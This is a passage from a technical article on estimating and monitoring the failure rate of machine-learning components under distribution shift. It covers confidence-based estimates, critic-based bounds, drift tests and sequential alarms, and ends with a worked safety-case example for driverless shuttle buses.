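The last two rows come from classifiers trained on some subtypes of each broad category and tested on others, like a dog classifier tested on breeds missing from its training data. All the methods did much worse on these two rows. The same kind of shift occurs in Wiesbrock's example of the missing black dogs, and whenever an unlisted factor suddenly becomes common.

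### Why confidence overstates performance

Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* why average confidence tends to be too optimistic. It measures how far the detector's probabilities are from the labels the detector itself predicts. These are the closest possible labels to those probabilities, so using any other labels would give an error estimate at least as high.

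This argument alone does not prove that the estimated error rate is too low, since an underconfident detector can be right more often than its confidence suggests. But the estimate must be too low if a detector with an average confidence of 95% reports a target in 40% of radar cells when only 10% contain one. The estimated error rate would be 5%, while at least 30% of the detector's answers would be wrong.

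The team used 71 recordings of sea radar from the Chinese coast, made in seas of varying roughness. They trained eight detectors on one recording each and tested every detector on the other 70. They averaged the results over bands of the true error rate so that the many easy recordings would not dominate. For detecting whether a target is present, estimates from average confidence were off by 32 points and those from ATC by 27, with the largest errors where the detectors did worst. Estimates from the team's own method were off by 3.8 points, and those from a version of it with a threshold by 2.2.

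That method compares the detector's outputs with the class proportions in the training data rather than with the detector's predicted labels, so it needs those proportions to stay the same. It suits a coast where the waves change but the amount of traffic stays constant. If a perfect, fully confident detector was trained where 10% of the cells contain a target, the method would estimate a 20% error rate on a day when 30% of them do.

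Class proportions also affect calibration. A network trained on few examples of a class tends to be underconfident about that class and overconfident about common ones, and a single temperature cannot correct both. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) therefore fit a separate temperature or threshold for each predicted class. Their tool, MOVAL, averages several performance estimates made this way. They evaluated it in 6,572 test settings, mostly using medical images that came from different clinics and scanners or were artificially damaged.

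For classification, MOVAL's accuracy estimates were off by an average of 3.1 points, compared with 4.9 for the best earlier method. F1 scores were much harder to estimate, though the average error fell from 20.6 points to 14.8. The developers chose a different combination of estimates for each task and metric, and a user without labels cannot know which combination suits a new task. They describe MOVAL as an aid to monitoring that cannot guarantee safety under arbitrary shifts. It works best when the patient population stays the same and only the scanner or imaging protocol changes. For more severe shifts, they recommend checking the estimate against a small labelled sample.

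### Bounds from a critic

A safety case needs an upper bound more than it needs a good average estimate. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, derive one from disagreement. Let $d(h,g)$ be the share of inputs on which classifiers $h$ and $g$ give different answers, and let $y^*$ stand for the correct answers. Since $d(h,y^*)$ is the error rate of $h$,

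$$\lambda_{\text{use}} = \lambda_{\text{test}} + d_{\text{use}}(h,y^*) - d_{\text{test}}(h,y^*)$$

Nobody knows $y^*$ in use, so the engineers replace it with something worse:

1. They train a second classifier, the critic $h'$, to agree with the component on test inputs and to disagree with it on deployment inputs. The critic is a simple linear function of the component's internal features or its output scores.
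2. On fresh inputs, they measure how much more often the two disagree in use than in the tests.
3. They add this gap to the test error, with an allowance for sampling error:

$$\lambda_{\text{use}} \le \hat{\lambda}_{\text{test}} + \hat{d}_{\text{use}}(h,h') - \hat{d}_{\text{test}}(h,h') + \sqrt{\frac{(n_{\text{test}}+4n_{\text{use}})\ln(1/\delta)}{2\,n_{\text{test}}\,n_{\text{use}}}}$$

The bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ if the correct answers do not produce a larger gap than the critic does. The reason to expect this is that the critic was chosen to make the gap large, whereas the correct answers were not. Suppose the test error is 5% and the critic disagrees with the component on 3% of test inputs and 21% of deployment inputs. With 10,000 inputs of each kind and $\delta = 0.01$, the bound is $5 + 18 + 3.4 = 26.4\%$.

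Rosenfeld and Garg counted how often each method's estimate was at least as high as the true error rate. A method that overestimates and underestimates equally often would pass this test about half the time.

| Method | Average miss (points) | True error no higher than the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.6 | 12% |
| ATC | 6.7 | 30% |
| Critic using output scores | 15.0 | 99% |
| Critic using internal features | 28.1 | 100% |

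The results exclude networks trained with domain-adversarial training, which makes a network's features for test and deployment inputs look alike. A critic then has difficulty distinguishing the two sets, so the gap stays small whether or not the component is accurate. For these networks, the share for the critic using output scores was 75%, compared with 99% for the others.

The bound also depends on how well the engineers train the critic. They cannot directly maximise a count of disagreements with the usual gradient methods, so they use a smooth objective instead. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* that with more than two classes, the earlier smooth objectives can lead to the wrong critic, even with unlimited data and a critic of unlimited flexibility.

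A critic maximizes the gap by disagreeing on every kind of input that is more frequent in use than in the tests. But with ten classes, the best critic under Rosenfeld and Garg's objective still agrees on inputs up to 1.8 times as frequent in use as in the tests. The measured gap is then too small, and the resulting bound may lie below the true error rate. This risk is greatest under mild shifts, because many of their inputs fall in this range.

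A corrected objective gave the larger gap in almost 80% of 130 comparisons. Even so, with either objective the bounds failed more often than they should have when $\delta$ was small, as it would be in a safety claim. Rosenfeld and Garg found no such excess. Part of the difference may be that they left domain-adversarial networks out of that check, while Marchant and colleagues included them in their comparisons.

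### Testing for a drop in accuracy

Sometimes an operator only needs to know whether accuracy has fallen by more than an acceptable margin $m$. The suitability filter, which Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025) present in *Suitability Filter*, turns this into a statistical test. It computes twelve signals from the classifier's outputs, such as its confidence and the gap between its two highest scores. A logistic regression, fitted on separate labelled data, converts them into a probability that each answer is correct. The filter averages these probabilities over the test inputs and the deployment inputs to get $\mu_{\text{test}}$ and $\mu_{\text{use}}$, and tests the hypothesis

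$$H_0: \mu_{\text{use}} < \mu_{\text{test}} - m$$

If the data reject this hypothesis, the filter returns "suitable". Otherwise it returns "inconclusive", so an operator with too little data does not get a "suitable" result by default.

The test limits the rate of false passes, for example to 5%, but only if the operator knows how far the predicted probabilities overstate accuracy. With overstatements $\Delta_{\text{test}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{use}}$, the corrected margin is

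$$m' = m + \Delta_{\text{test}} - \Delta_{\text{use}}$$

If the acceptable drop is 3 points and the probabilities overstate accuracy by 1 point in the tests and 5 points in use, $m'$ is −1, so the estimated accuracy has to be at least 1 point higher in use than in the tests. Measuring $\Delta_{\text{use}}$ takes labelled deployment data, which would also give the accuracy directly. The filter therefore saves work only if the correction remains valid for later data or for similar users.

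Pouget and colleagues left out the correction in their experiments. On satellite images, with a margin of zero, the filter never passed a classifier whose accuracy had dropped by more than 3 points. That result covers about 8,400 of nearly 29,000 experiments. But the full set of experiments uses only 46 sets of user data and three models, so it contains at most 138 distinct pairs of a model and a data set. The filter addresses only covariate shift and average accuracy, and its developers exclude safety-critical uses in which the worst case matters. An operator who repeats the test every day needs a further correction for the number of tests.

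### Errors of points and claims of one in a thousand

Most of the average errors above lie between 1 and 30 percentage points, while a claim of one failure in 1,000 inputs concerns a failure rate of 0.1 points. The pedestrian detector's failure rate was much higher in the delivery vans, but it rose by only 0.72 points, which is less than the smallest average error in Garg and colleagues' results, 0.8 points.

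The estimates would probably be off by less for a component that seldom fails, but these studies do not demonstrate useful accuracy at one failure in 1,000. Average confidence would have to distinguish an accuracy of 99.9% from one of 99.7%, and checking that the calibration is that good in use takes about as many labels as testing the component directly. ATC has almost no errors from which to set its threshold. After 3,000 failure-free tests, any threshold below the lowest test score fits, and the estimated failure rate is zero unless some deployment inputs score below that threshold. The standard 95% upper bound on the failure rate from the same tests is 1 in 1,000. Neither estimate reflects failures that are both rare and confident, such as when the detector classifies a pedestrian as background with high confidence.

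The allowance for sampling error in the critic's bound shrinks slowly. With $\delta = 0.01$ and unlimited deployment data, reducing it to 0.1 percentage points would take 9.2 million labelled test inputs, partly because the formula does not use the fact that errors are rare.

A small random sample of labelled inputs from deployment is often more useful than any of these methods. If the true error rate is 10%, an estimate from 100 such inputs is off by about 2.4 percentage points on average. That is a smaller error than ATC's in five of the seven rows of the comparison above, and the estimate requires no assumption about the type of shift. Estimates without labels are therefore most useful while labels are delayed, as with loans and subscriptions, or for deciding where to spend a small labelling budget.

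For a safety claim, an estimated 10-point drop in accuracy is a good reason to restrict operation and label a sample, even though the cause may turn out to be harmless. An estimate that shows no drop cannot justify continued operation, because a shared error, a broken join or a changed definition of the correct answer can lower accuracy without changing the estimate.

The estimates can still support a numerical claim indirectly. Prediction-powered testing can use calibrated confidence as its guesses. Labels for a random sample of inputs then correct the average guess, even if the confidence is misleading in the new conditions.

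## Detecting drift while the component is in use

A component that met its target at launch can later miss it, so operators have to keep monitoring it. They can check whether the inputs have changed or whether the failure rate has risen, and one can happen without the other. If the delivery vans stop driving at night, their images change a great deal, but the pedestrian detector fails less often. When the threshold for high blood pressure dropped, the inputs stayed the same but the failure rate rose. Operators can compare inputs without labels, but they need labels, or an assumption that replaces them, to measure the failure rate.

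### Comparing old and new inputs

A two-sample test takes inputs from the test data and from recent use, and calculates how surprising their differences would be if both came from the same distribution. For a single number, such as the brightness of an image, a common choice is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures

$$D = \max_z \left|F_{\text{test}}(z) - F_{\text{use}}(z)\right|$$

where $F(z)$ is the share of inputs with a value of at most $z$. At a 5% false alarm rate, $D$ has to exceed about 0.06 with 1,000 inputs from each source, and about 0.002 with a million.

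A new condition that makes up 5% of the inputs shifts the true distribution by at most 0.05, so a test with 1,000 inputs will usually miss it, even if the component fails on every one of those inputs. With a million inputs, the test raises an alarm over a shift of 0.002, which may have no effect on failures.

Images contain too many pixel values to test one by one. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared ways to reduce each image to a few numbers before testing. The experiments altered handwritten digits and small photographs, for example by adding noise or removing part of one class, and tested samples of 10 to 10,000 images for drift. The best results came from testing the outputs of a classifier already trained for the task. With ten classes, this method runs a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each class probability and raises an alarm if any of the ten tests is significant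 at 0.5% (5% divided by ten).

These outputs can hide a shift, as the compressed codes used for density estimation can, because different images can produce the same output. Rabanser and colleagues consider a completely hidden shift very unlikely unless someone causes it on purpose. But if a detector gives the same output for a person it misses as for an empty street, it would hide a shift towards images of people it misses, which is the most important shift to detect.

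To judge whether a detected shift is harmful, Rabanser and colleagues suggest training a classifier to tell the two sets of images apart, labelling the images it most confidently assigns to deployment, and testing the component on those. This quickly finds the new kind of input, but the selected images are the most unusual ones, so the error rate on them is not the failure rate in use.

Tests that monitor correlations between features can also raise false alarms when a spurious correlation changes, according to *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026). But *MAGDiff* (2023) points out that an alarm can be worth investigating even when accuracy hasn't changed, because it may reveal a wrong assumption or a change in deployment conditions.

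The absence of an alarm is harder to interpret, because drift can leave label-free signals unchanged. In the experiments in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026), changing only the relation between inputs and outcomes did not change any label-free signal in any time window in either application. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes attacks in which fraudsters deliberately change the pattern of fraud while the distribution of the inputs stays the same.

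### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

If an operator repeats a test that has a 5% false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm rises above 5%. With independent daily tests, it reaches 51% after 14 days and 99% after 90. Tests that reuse the accumulated data are correlated, so the chance rises more slowly. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) simulated an ordinary lower confidence bound that was supposed to be wrong 10% of the time. When they recalculated it as new data arrived, the share of runs in which it had been wrong at least once soon passed 10%.

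The operator could divide the 5% among all future tests, for example by giving test number $i$ a share proportional to $1/i^2$. The hundredth test would then have to be significant at the 3-in-a-million level. This limits false alarms but makes real changes harder to detect, because it does not account for the overlap between the tests.

Sequential tests allow the operator to look at any time. The version in Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, works like a series of bets. An imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets that the failure rate exceeds a limit $r$. After $t$ labelled inputs, the gambler has

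$$M_t = \prod_{i=1}^{t}\left(1 + s_i\,(z_i - r)\right)$$

Here $z_i$ is 1 if the component failed on input $i$ and 0 otherwise, and the stake $s_i$ may depend only on earlier results. If the failure rate never exceeds $r$, no bet has a positive expected gain, and the probability that the money ever reaches $1/\delta$ is at most $\delta$. For a 5% false alarm rate, the alarm goes off when the money reaches 20. The 5% limit applies over the component's whole life, however often the operator checks. The method needs a label after each decision.

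### An alarm when two bounds separate

The limit $r$ usually comes from test data, which have their own sampling error. Podkopaev and Ramdas allow for this by comparing two bounds:

1. From labelled test data, calculate an upper bound $U$ on the original failure rate that is wrong with probability at most $\delta_S$. With 1,000 test inputs, their bound was about 2.5 percentage points above the measured rate.
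2. Choose a tolerance $m$, the largest increase that is acceptable.
3. As labels arrive from use, calculate a lower bound $L_t$ on the average failure rate so far. The probability that this bound is ever wrong must be at most $\delta_T$.
4. Raise an alarm as soon as $L_t > U + m$.

If both bounds are correct, an alarm means that the average failure rate in use has risen by more than $m$. A false alarm therefore requires at least one bound to be wrong, so the probability of any false alarm is at most $\delta_S + \delta_T$, however long the monitor runs.

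The guarantee holds for any kind of shift, including concept shift, even if the distribution keeps changing. It requires independent inputs and a loss with known limits, such as 0 for a correct answer and 1 for a failure. The labelled inputs must also represent all the inputs in use. A bank learns whether borrowers default only if it granted them a loan, so its labelled inputs leave out the applicants it rejected. Labels may arrive late and in batches, but this delays the alarm.

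A tolerance can greatly lengthen the delay before an alarm. The pedestrian detector's 38 failures in 10,000 tests gave a 95% upper bound of 0.50%, and its true failure rate in the vans is 1.1%. With no tolerance and $\delta_T = 0.05$, a betting test with ideal stakes needs about 1,100 labelled images from the vans, including about 12 failures. A tolerance of half a percentage point raises the alarm level to 1.0%, just below the true rate, and the same test then needs about 61,000 labelled images, including about 670 failures.

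The method can also ignore harmless changes. Podkopaev and Ramdas fed altered images to a digit classifier and set the alarm to detect a 10-point rise in the classifier's error rate. Of the alterations they show, only moving the digit within the image consistently set off the alarm, although it looks like the mildest to a person. In a similar test with photographs, only the densest of three levels of fog consistently set it off.

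### How many failures come before the alarm

Suppose a component fails on 1 input in 10,000, and the operator wants an 80% chance of noticing a rise to 2 in 10,000, with 5% false alarms. If the old rate $\lambda_0$ is known exactly and the operator runs a single test, the number of labelled inputs is

$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{\lambda_0} + 0.842\sqrt{\lambda_1}}{\lambda_1 - \lambda_0}\right)^2 \approx 80{,}000$$

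where $\lambda_1$ is the new rate. The formula treats failure counts as normally distributed. An exact calculation gives about 91,000 inputs, with 9 expected failures at the old rate, 18 at the new one and an alarm at 15.

A betting test takes about as long. With $r = 0.0001$ and a stake of 1, each failure doubles the gambler's money and each success reduces it by 0.01%. After 80,000 inputs with 16 failures, the gambler has $2^{16} \times e^{-8} \approx 22$, just above the alarm level of 20. With 8 failures, the gambler would have 0.09. If the rate is already 2 in 10,000 when monitoring starts, the test raises the alarm after about 84,000 labelled inputs on average.

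If every input had a label, the component would fail about 17 times before the alarm. Few operators can label everything. If they label a random 1% of inputs, collecting 84,000 labels takes 8.4 million inputs, on which the component fails about 1,700 times. Half of those failures would have happened at the old rate anyway, so the delay adds about 850. The alarm would come after eight days for a fleet that processes a million images a day, and after more than two years for one that processes 10,000.

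Priye and colleagues measured such a delay for a classifier that sorts users' requests and passes uncertain ones on. They left the inputs unchanged and turned some confident correct answers into errors. Their monitor labelled 5% of the traffic and checked two signals at 40 checkpoints, with a correction for repeated testing. It detected only 11.3% of cases of a 2.5% shift within 2,000 probes.

That result depends heavily on the number of labels. Suppose the error rate rises from 5% to 7.5%, and a 5% false alarm rate is divided among the 80 combinations of signal and checkpoint, which leaves 0.0625% for each test. One such test would detect the rise over 90% of the time with 2,000 labels, but only about 2% of the time with 100 labels (5% of 2,000). The experiment therefore illustrates the risk of combining few labels with a strict correction, and its 11.3% figure is not a general limit on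 what monitors can detect.

### An error predictor instead of labels

When labels are unavailable, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, replace them with a second model that predicts the size of the component's error on each input. They found these predictions too inaccurate to average directly, so they use them only to flag inputs with a probable large error. On labelled data, they choose the cutoffs that catch the most large errors while keeping false flags below 20% of all flags. In use, the lower bound on the share of large errors is

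$$L_t = (\text{share of inputs flagged so far}) - (\text{share of false flags in the labelled data}) - (\text{allowance for sampling error})$$

For example, if the predictor flags 20% of inputs in use and wrongly flagged 1% of the labelled data, then before the allowance, at least 19% of inputs have large errors. The method raises an alarm when $L_t$ exceeds an upper bound calculated from the labelled data.

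The guarantee on false alarms requires that false flags make up no larger a share of all inputs in use than in the labelled data. In the experiments, this condition held only about half the time. The excess was often below 1 percentage point, which matters little if 10% of inputs have large errors. But for a component claimed to fail once in 1,000 inputs, an excess of 1 percentage point is ten times the failure rate.

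The reported results are for a more sensitive version, which looks for a rise in the errors that the predictor catches rather than in all large errors. On thousands of artificial shifts in four datasets, it detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. Directly averaging the predicted errors detected 67% of the harmful shifts, and 41% of the alarms were false.

In census data with real differences between American states and years, the method detected only 48% of harmful shifts, and 2% of its alarms were false. The alarms were fast, coming on average at input 3,727, which was 427 inputs after the shift began.

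Amoukou and colleagues also tested Detectron, which trains a classifier to disagree with the component on new inputs, much like Rosenfeld and Garg's critic. With 1,000 inputs and no shift yet, Detectron raised a false alarm in 1,493 of 1,700 runs, while the error predictor raised none. Once shifts occurred, Detectron detected up to 98% of the harmful ones, but about 60% of its alarms were false. With the largest samples, the error predictor detected 74% of the harmful shifts, with 4% false alarms.

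An error predictor learns where the component used to fail, so it cannot detect a change in the correct answers. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) trains a similar predictor on a small labelled sample from the new population. This predictor is up to date, but the operator needs labels again to train it.

### A few labels and many guesses

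Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, turn prediction-powered testing into a way of monitoring. A second model guesses the correct answers for unlabelled inputs, and at each step the estimated failure rate is

$$\hat{\lambda}_t = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} g(\tilde{x}_j) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(y_i - \eta\,g(x_i)\right)$$

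The guess $g$ is 1 if the second model disagrees with the component's answer. There are $N$ unlabelled inputs $\tilde{x}_j$ and $n$ labelled inputs $x_i$, and $y_i = 1$ if the component failed on $x_i$. $\eta$ sets the weight of the guesses. The monitor averages these estimates over time and applies Podkopaev and Ramdas's alarm rule. The false alarm guarantee holds however bad the guesses are, as long as the labelled and unlabelled inputs at each step come from the same distribution.

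The measured savings are modest. In an image test with 1 labelled and 15 unlabelled inputs per step, the average failure rate crossed the limit at step 600. The alarm came at about step 760, compared with 800 using labels alone, so the method saved 40 labels and shortened the delay by a fifth. A monitor with no labels raised no alarm during the test. In a question-answering test with a language model, the rate crossed the limit at step 280, and the alarm came at about step 500, compared with 530 using labels alone. Better guesses brought the alarm forward to about step 450.

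The image test allowed false alarms in up to 25% of runs, and 20 percentage points of that allowance were for the bound in use. Under the paper's delay formula, reducing those 20 points to 5 would make the delay about 1.9 times as long.

The savings may almost disappear when failures are rare. If the failure rate rises from 1 to 2 in 10,000, as before, and the second model catches 80% of failures but disagrees with 1 correct answer in 1,000, it flags about six correct answers for every failure it catches. With 15 unlabelled inputs per label, the paper's formula gives a delay of about 158,000 labelled inputs without the guesses and 155,000 with them, using the value of $\eta$ that minimises the noise. (The betting test needed only 84,000 because its stake suited the new rate.) With $\eta = 1$, the delay would rise to almost 800,000. Zhang and colleagues adjust $\eta$ from past data, which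 helps to avoid this mistake.

### Sudden, gradual and seasonal drift

How quickly a monitor responds also depends on the shape of the drift.

| Monitor | Sudden | Gradual | Seasonal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs compared with last week's | Detects large changes | Misses small weekly steps | Misses slow changes of season |
| Inputs compared with the test data | Detects large changes | Detects it once the total is large | May raise an alarm every year |
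| Average failure rate since launch | Slow after a long good record | Slow | Good months can hide bad ones |
| Bets on the current failure rate | Slow after a long good record, unless restarted | Same weakness | Good months use up the gambler's money |

Suppose the share of night images in the vans rises from 10% to 50% over 80 weeks, or half a percentage point a week. With 1,000 images a week, chance alone changes the measured share by 1.3 to 2.2 points from one week to the next. Comparing each week with the previous one will therefore probably miss the drift, while the failure rate climbs from 0.38% to 1.1%. Comparing each week with the original test data would reveal it.

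An average since launch has the opposite weakness, because it responds slowly to change. If a component has failed on 1% of 10,000 labelled inputs and suddenly starts to fail on 5%, the average takes another 3,333 labelled inputs to reach 2%, even without sampling error. If the earlier record covers 100,000 inputs, it takes 33,333. Seasonal changes can go undetected. If a component fails on 1% of inputs in summer and 4% in winter, the average after a full year is 2.5%. A monitor that starts in summer with a limit of 3% would never raise an alarm, although the component exceeds the limit every winter. Podkopaev and Ramdas's method and prediction-powered monitoring both track this average, so they suit lasting deterioration better than short or recurring episodes.

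Bets on the current failure rate avoid the averaging, but a gambler with a fixed stake loses money while the component works well. In the example with 1 and 2 failures in 10,000, a million labelled inputs at the old rate leave the gambler with about $e^{-31}$ of the starting money. Detecting the doubled rate then takes almost 900,000 more labelled inputs. Smaller stakes during good periods reduce the loss. The operator can also keep starting new tests and raise an alarm when any of them does, as Podkopaev and Ramdas describe. If the operator starts one every 10,000 labelled inputs and sets the alarm level at 1,000 instead of 20, false alarms will be at least 10 million labelled inputs apart on average. The doubled rate then takes roughly 190,000 labelled inputs to detect, however long the component worked well beforehand.

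Conformal test martingales, another family of sequential tests, check whether the data still look like independent draws from a single distribution. In simulations by Podkopaev and Ramdas, they consistently detected only sharp drifts. They reacted similarly to a slow drift that hardly affected accuracy and to one that reduced it substantially. They also failed to detect a harmful shift present from the first day of use, because later inputs resembled earlier ones.

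## Building one claim from profile, tests and monitoring

In this invented example, a town runs driverless shuttle buses by day and night, in dry weather and in rain. A classifier on each bus labels every new object in the camera's view, and labelling a person as a post counts as a failure. The operator wants an upper bound on the failure probability per input. As in the safety arguments of Dong and colleagues, an input is the image in which an object first becomes large enough to classify, so each object counts once, however many frames it appears in.

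Testers ran the classifier on 35,000 labelled images. In spring, the operator logged 3,000 independently sampled inputs from the service and noted the condition of each, but not whether the classifier was right.

| Condition | Tests | Failures | Measured rate | Inputs in log | Share of log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 20,000 | 4 | 0.0002 | 1,800 | 60% |
| Night | 10,000 | 10 | 0.001 | 900 | 30% |
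| Rain | 5,000 | 15 | 0.003 | 300 | 10% |

Weighting the measured rates by the log gives an estimate of 0.00072, or about 7 failures in 10,000 inputs.

### Dividing the error probability

A 95% upper bound may be too low in 5% of repetitions. Here it could be too low because the classifier was lucky in the tests or because the log happened to contain too little night or rain. The engineers allow 2.5% for each. If $u_i$ is the upper bound on the failure rate in condition $i$ and $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of profiles that the log leaves open, then

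$$\lambda \le \max_{p \in \mathcal{P}} \sum_i p_i u_i$$

This holds whenever all the test and profile bounds hold, so it fails in at most 2.5% + 2.5% = 5% of repetitions.

For the tests, the engineers split their 2.5% equally among the three conditions. The Clopper–Pearson bounds, each with an error probability of 0.83%, are 0.00059 by day, 0.00205 at night and 0.00542 in rain. For the profile, the worst case has as much rain and night as the log allows. Splitting the other 2.5% between these two shares gives at most 11.3% rain and 31.9% night, which leaves 56.8% for clear days. The bound is

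$$0.568 \times 0.00059 + 0.319 \times 0.00205 + 0.113 \times 0.00542 \approx 0.0016$$

This bound is more than twice the estimate, mostly because the tests produced few failures. If the engineers knew the profile exactly, the bound would still be 0.0015. They could give the tests 4% and the profile 1%, which would lower the bound from 0.00160 to 0.00155, but they have to choose the split before they see the data.

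Bounding each condition separately also makes the combined bound much looser, because it allows for unlucky test results in all three at once. The Fay and Feuer interval, which bounds the weighted sum directly, gives 0.0011 at the same worst profile. That interval is approximate, so the engineers keep the exact bounds for the safety claim.

### Conditions nobody listed

The calculation so far assumes that the buses meet only clear days, night and rain. Nobody saw anything else in the log, but a condition with a small share could easily have escaped 3,000 samples. The largest share $s$ that the log allows at 97.5% confidence satisfies

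$$(1-s)^{3000} = 0.025$$

so $s$ is about 0.0012. There are no tests for conditions that nobody thought of, so the engineers assume that the classifier always fails in them. With this log and this division of the 5%, even a classifier that never failed in the listed conditions could not get a bound below 0.0012.

The actual allowance is slightly larger, because the 2.5% for the profile must also cover the shares of night and rain. The engineers give 2% to the unlisted conditions and 0.25% each to night and rain. The unlisted share is then at most 0.0013, night at most 32.4% and rain at most 11.6%. The listed conditions contribute 0.0016 to the bound and the unlisted ones 0.0013, for a total of 0.0029, so the operator can claim a failure probability of at most 0.003.

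The allowance works only if someone looked at each logged image and had the option of marking it as outside all three classes. Software that sorts images by the time of day and the state of the wipers will classify fog as "clear day", so a count of zero will not be evidence about conditions outside the classes. The allowance also doesn't cover rare situations within a class, such as a low sun on a clear day. For those, the claim relies on the separate assumption that the tests in each class resemble the conditions in service.

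*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, sensibly allows a safety argument to rely on a control only if there is evidence that the control works. The operator therefore can't reduce the allowance for unlisted conditions just by assuming that the classifier gets some unfamiliar images right or that a monitor would stop the bus. A monitor that caught half of all failures in these conditions would cut the allowance to 0.00065, but engineers can test it only on conditions they can name, such as fog or smoke, and it may miss failures in conditions they didn't foresee.

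### Which data to collect next

Suppose the operator can afford 10,000 more inputs, the measured failure rates and shares stay the same, and no unlisted condition turns up.

| Extra data | New bound |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0029 |
| 10,000 clear-day tests | 0.0029 |
| 10,000 night tests | 0.0028 |
| 10,000 rain tests | 0.0028 |
| 10,000 logged inputs, sorted by condition only | 0.0019 |

The extra log entries help far more than the tests, even though nobody has to check the classifier's answers on those entries. They reduce the allowance for unlisted conditions from 0.0013 to 0.0003. With the present log, even unlimited tests would leave the bound at 0.0021.

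Checking the answers on the logged inputs is better still. If the estimate of 0.00072 is right, the 3,000 inputs already in the log contain about two failures, which would give a 95% upper bound of 0.0021. This bound needs no condition classes and no allowance for unlisted ones, because a random sample of service inputs includes conditions in proportion to how often they occur. With 13,000 checked inputs and nine failures, the bound would be 0.0012.

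The smaller sample has a 17% chance of containing four or more failures, which would give a bound above 0.003. The operator has to choose the method before anyone checks the answers, because taking whichever bound turns out lower would raise the error probability above 5%.

The calculation by condition remains useful because the engineers can update it when the mix changes, by combining the old test results with a new log. A direct bound from the spring log applies only to the spring mix.

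### The claim as a safety argument

Dong and colleagues set out such results in the claims–arguments–evidence notation. An argument links each claim to the subclaims below it, and evidence supports the lowest ones. Every assumption behind an argument becomes a side-claim, which needs support of its own. For the buses, the top claim is:

> From May to September, on the current routes, version 4.2 of the classifier fails on at most 3 in 1,000 inputs, at 95% confidence.

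The claim is tied to the profile in the spring log. The notation has five standard kinds of argument, and this case uses all of them:

1. **Concretion** gives a vague claim a precise meaning. "The classifier is reliable enough" becomes "its failure probability is at most 0.003".
2. **Substitution** replaces one object with an equivalent one, here the summer's inputs with the profile in the spring log.
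3. **Decomposition** splits the failure probability into clear day, night, rain and unlisted conditions.
4. **Evidence incorporation** attaches the test records and the log.
5. **Calculation** combines them into the bound of 0.0029.

Most of the work lies in the side-claims.

| Side-claim | Evidence | Observation that withdraws the top claim |
|---|---|---|
| The service keeps the spring profile | A new log of 3,000 inputs every month | A recomputed bound above 0.003, or a new route |
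| The classifier fails as often in each condition as in the tests | Test images sampled from the buses' own cameras | An alarm that a condition's failure rate exceeds its bound |
| Inputs are independent | One image per object, spread over many trips | Failures that cluster in a few trips |
| The log contains no unlisted condition | Two people sorted every image | One input outside the three classes |
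| The labels are right | A second labeller checked a sample | Failures that the first labeller had passed as correct |
| The buses run what the testers tested | A version number on every record | A change to the network, the camera or the image compression |

The margin is so thin that one unlisted input would use it up. If one image in a log of 3,000 showed fog, the bound would rise to about 0.0036.

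These checks depend on what the buses record. Salako and Muhammad describe a log that stores the software version, operating conditions and input data needed to judge each decision later. The rule for judging a decision must not depend on the component's own score.

The safety analysis of the whole bus also needs to justify the limit of 0.003. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, shows how to derive a requirement for a stop-sign detector. Hawkins starts from the permissible number of missed signs per 1,000 miles and uses the number of signs a car meets to convert this into a probability per sign. After allowing for braking distance and the number of detections the car needs, Hawkins concludes that the detector must detect signs within 80 metres in 95% of frames. Whether this requirement is adequate depends on how the missed 5%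 of frames are distributed. If they are scattered, the car will still see every sign several times, but if they cluster, it could miss one sign in 20 completely.

An average failure rate can also hide a higher rate in one condition. The buses' claim allows 3 failures in 1,000 inputs overall, but the bound for rain alone is 5.4 in 1,000. According to Hawkins, ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to tell the designers of the wider system when a component meets its safety requirements in only part of its input space. If the buses need at most 3 failures in 1,000 in every condition, the developers have to report rain as a known weakness. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance recompute the confidence in their parking system's detector from the current conditions around the car.

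### What an alarm should trigger

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles (third edition, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, UL, 2023), makes monitoring part of the safety case. It requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements with a threshold, each attached to a claim. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) explain in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* that a value beyond the threshold means the claim is false, but a value within it does not prove the claim true. An operator may use indicators that count past harm, such as accidents, but the standard also requires indicators that give early warning. It also requires a review of the indicators with every software update.

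The last column of the table above is a list of such indicators. The right response depends on which side-claim has failed.

**The mix has changed.** The test results still apply, so the engineers recompute the bound. Suppose September is wet and the new log has 1,350 clear-day inputs, 900 at night and 750 in rain. The bound rises from 0.0029 to 0.0037, which is over the 0.003 limit, so the operator has to withdraw the claim. If the buses stop running in rain, the bound for the remaining service is 0.00295. Even an unlimited number of extra rain tests, at the measured failure rate, would leave the bound for the full service slightly above 0.003. Another 10,000 logged inputs with the same mix would lower it to 0.0026, so the operator can suspend service in rain while the log grows.

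**The failure rate has risen in one condition.** The old test results no longer describe the classifier's behaviour there, so recomputing the claim with them is pointless. The operator should exclude that condition, find the cause and run new tests. A sequential alarm based on labelled inputs can detect the rise, but only after some failures.

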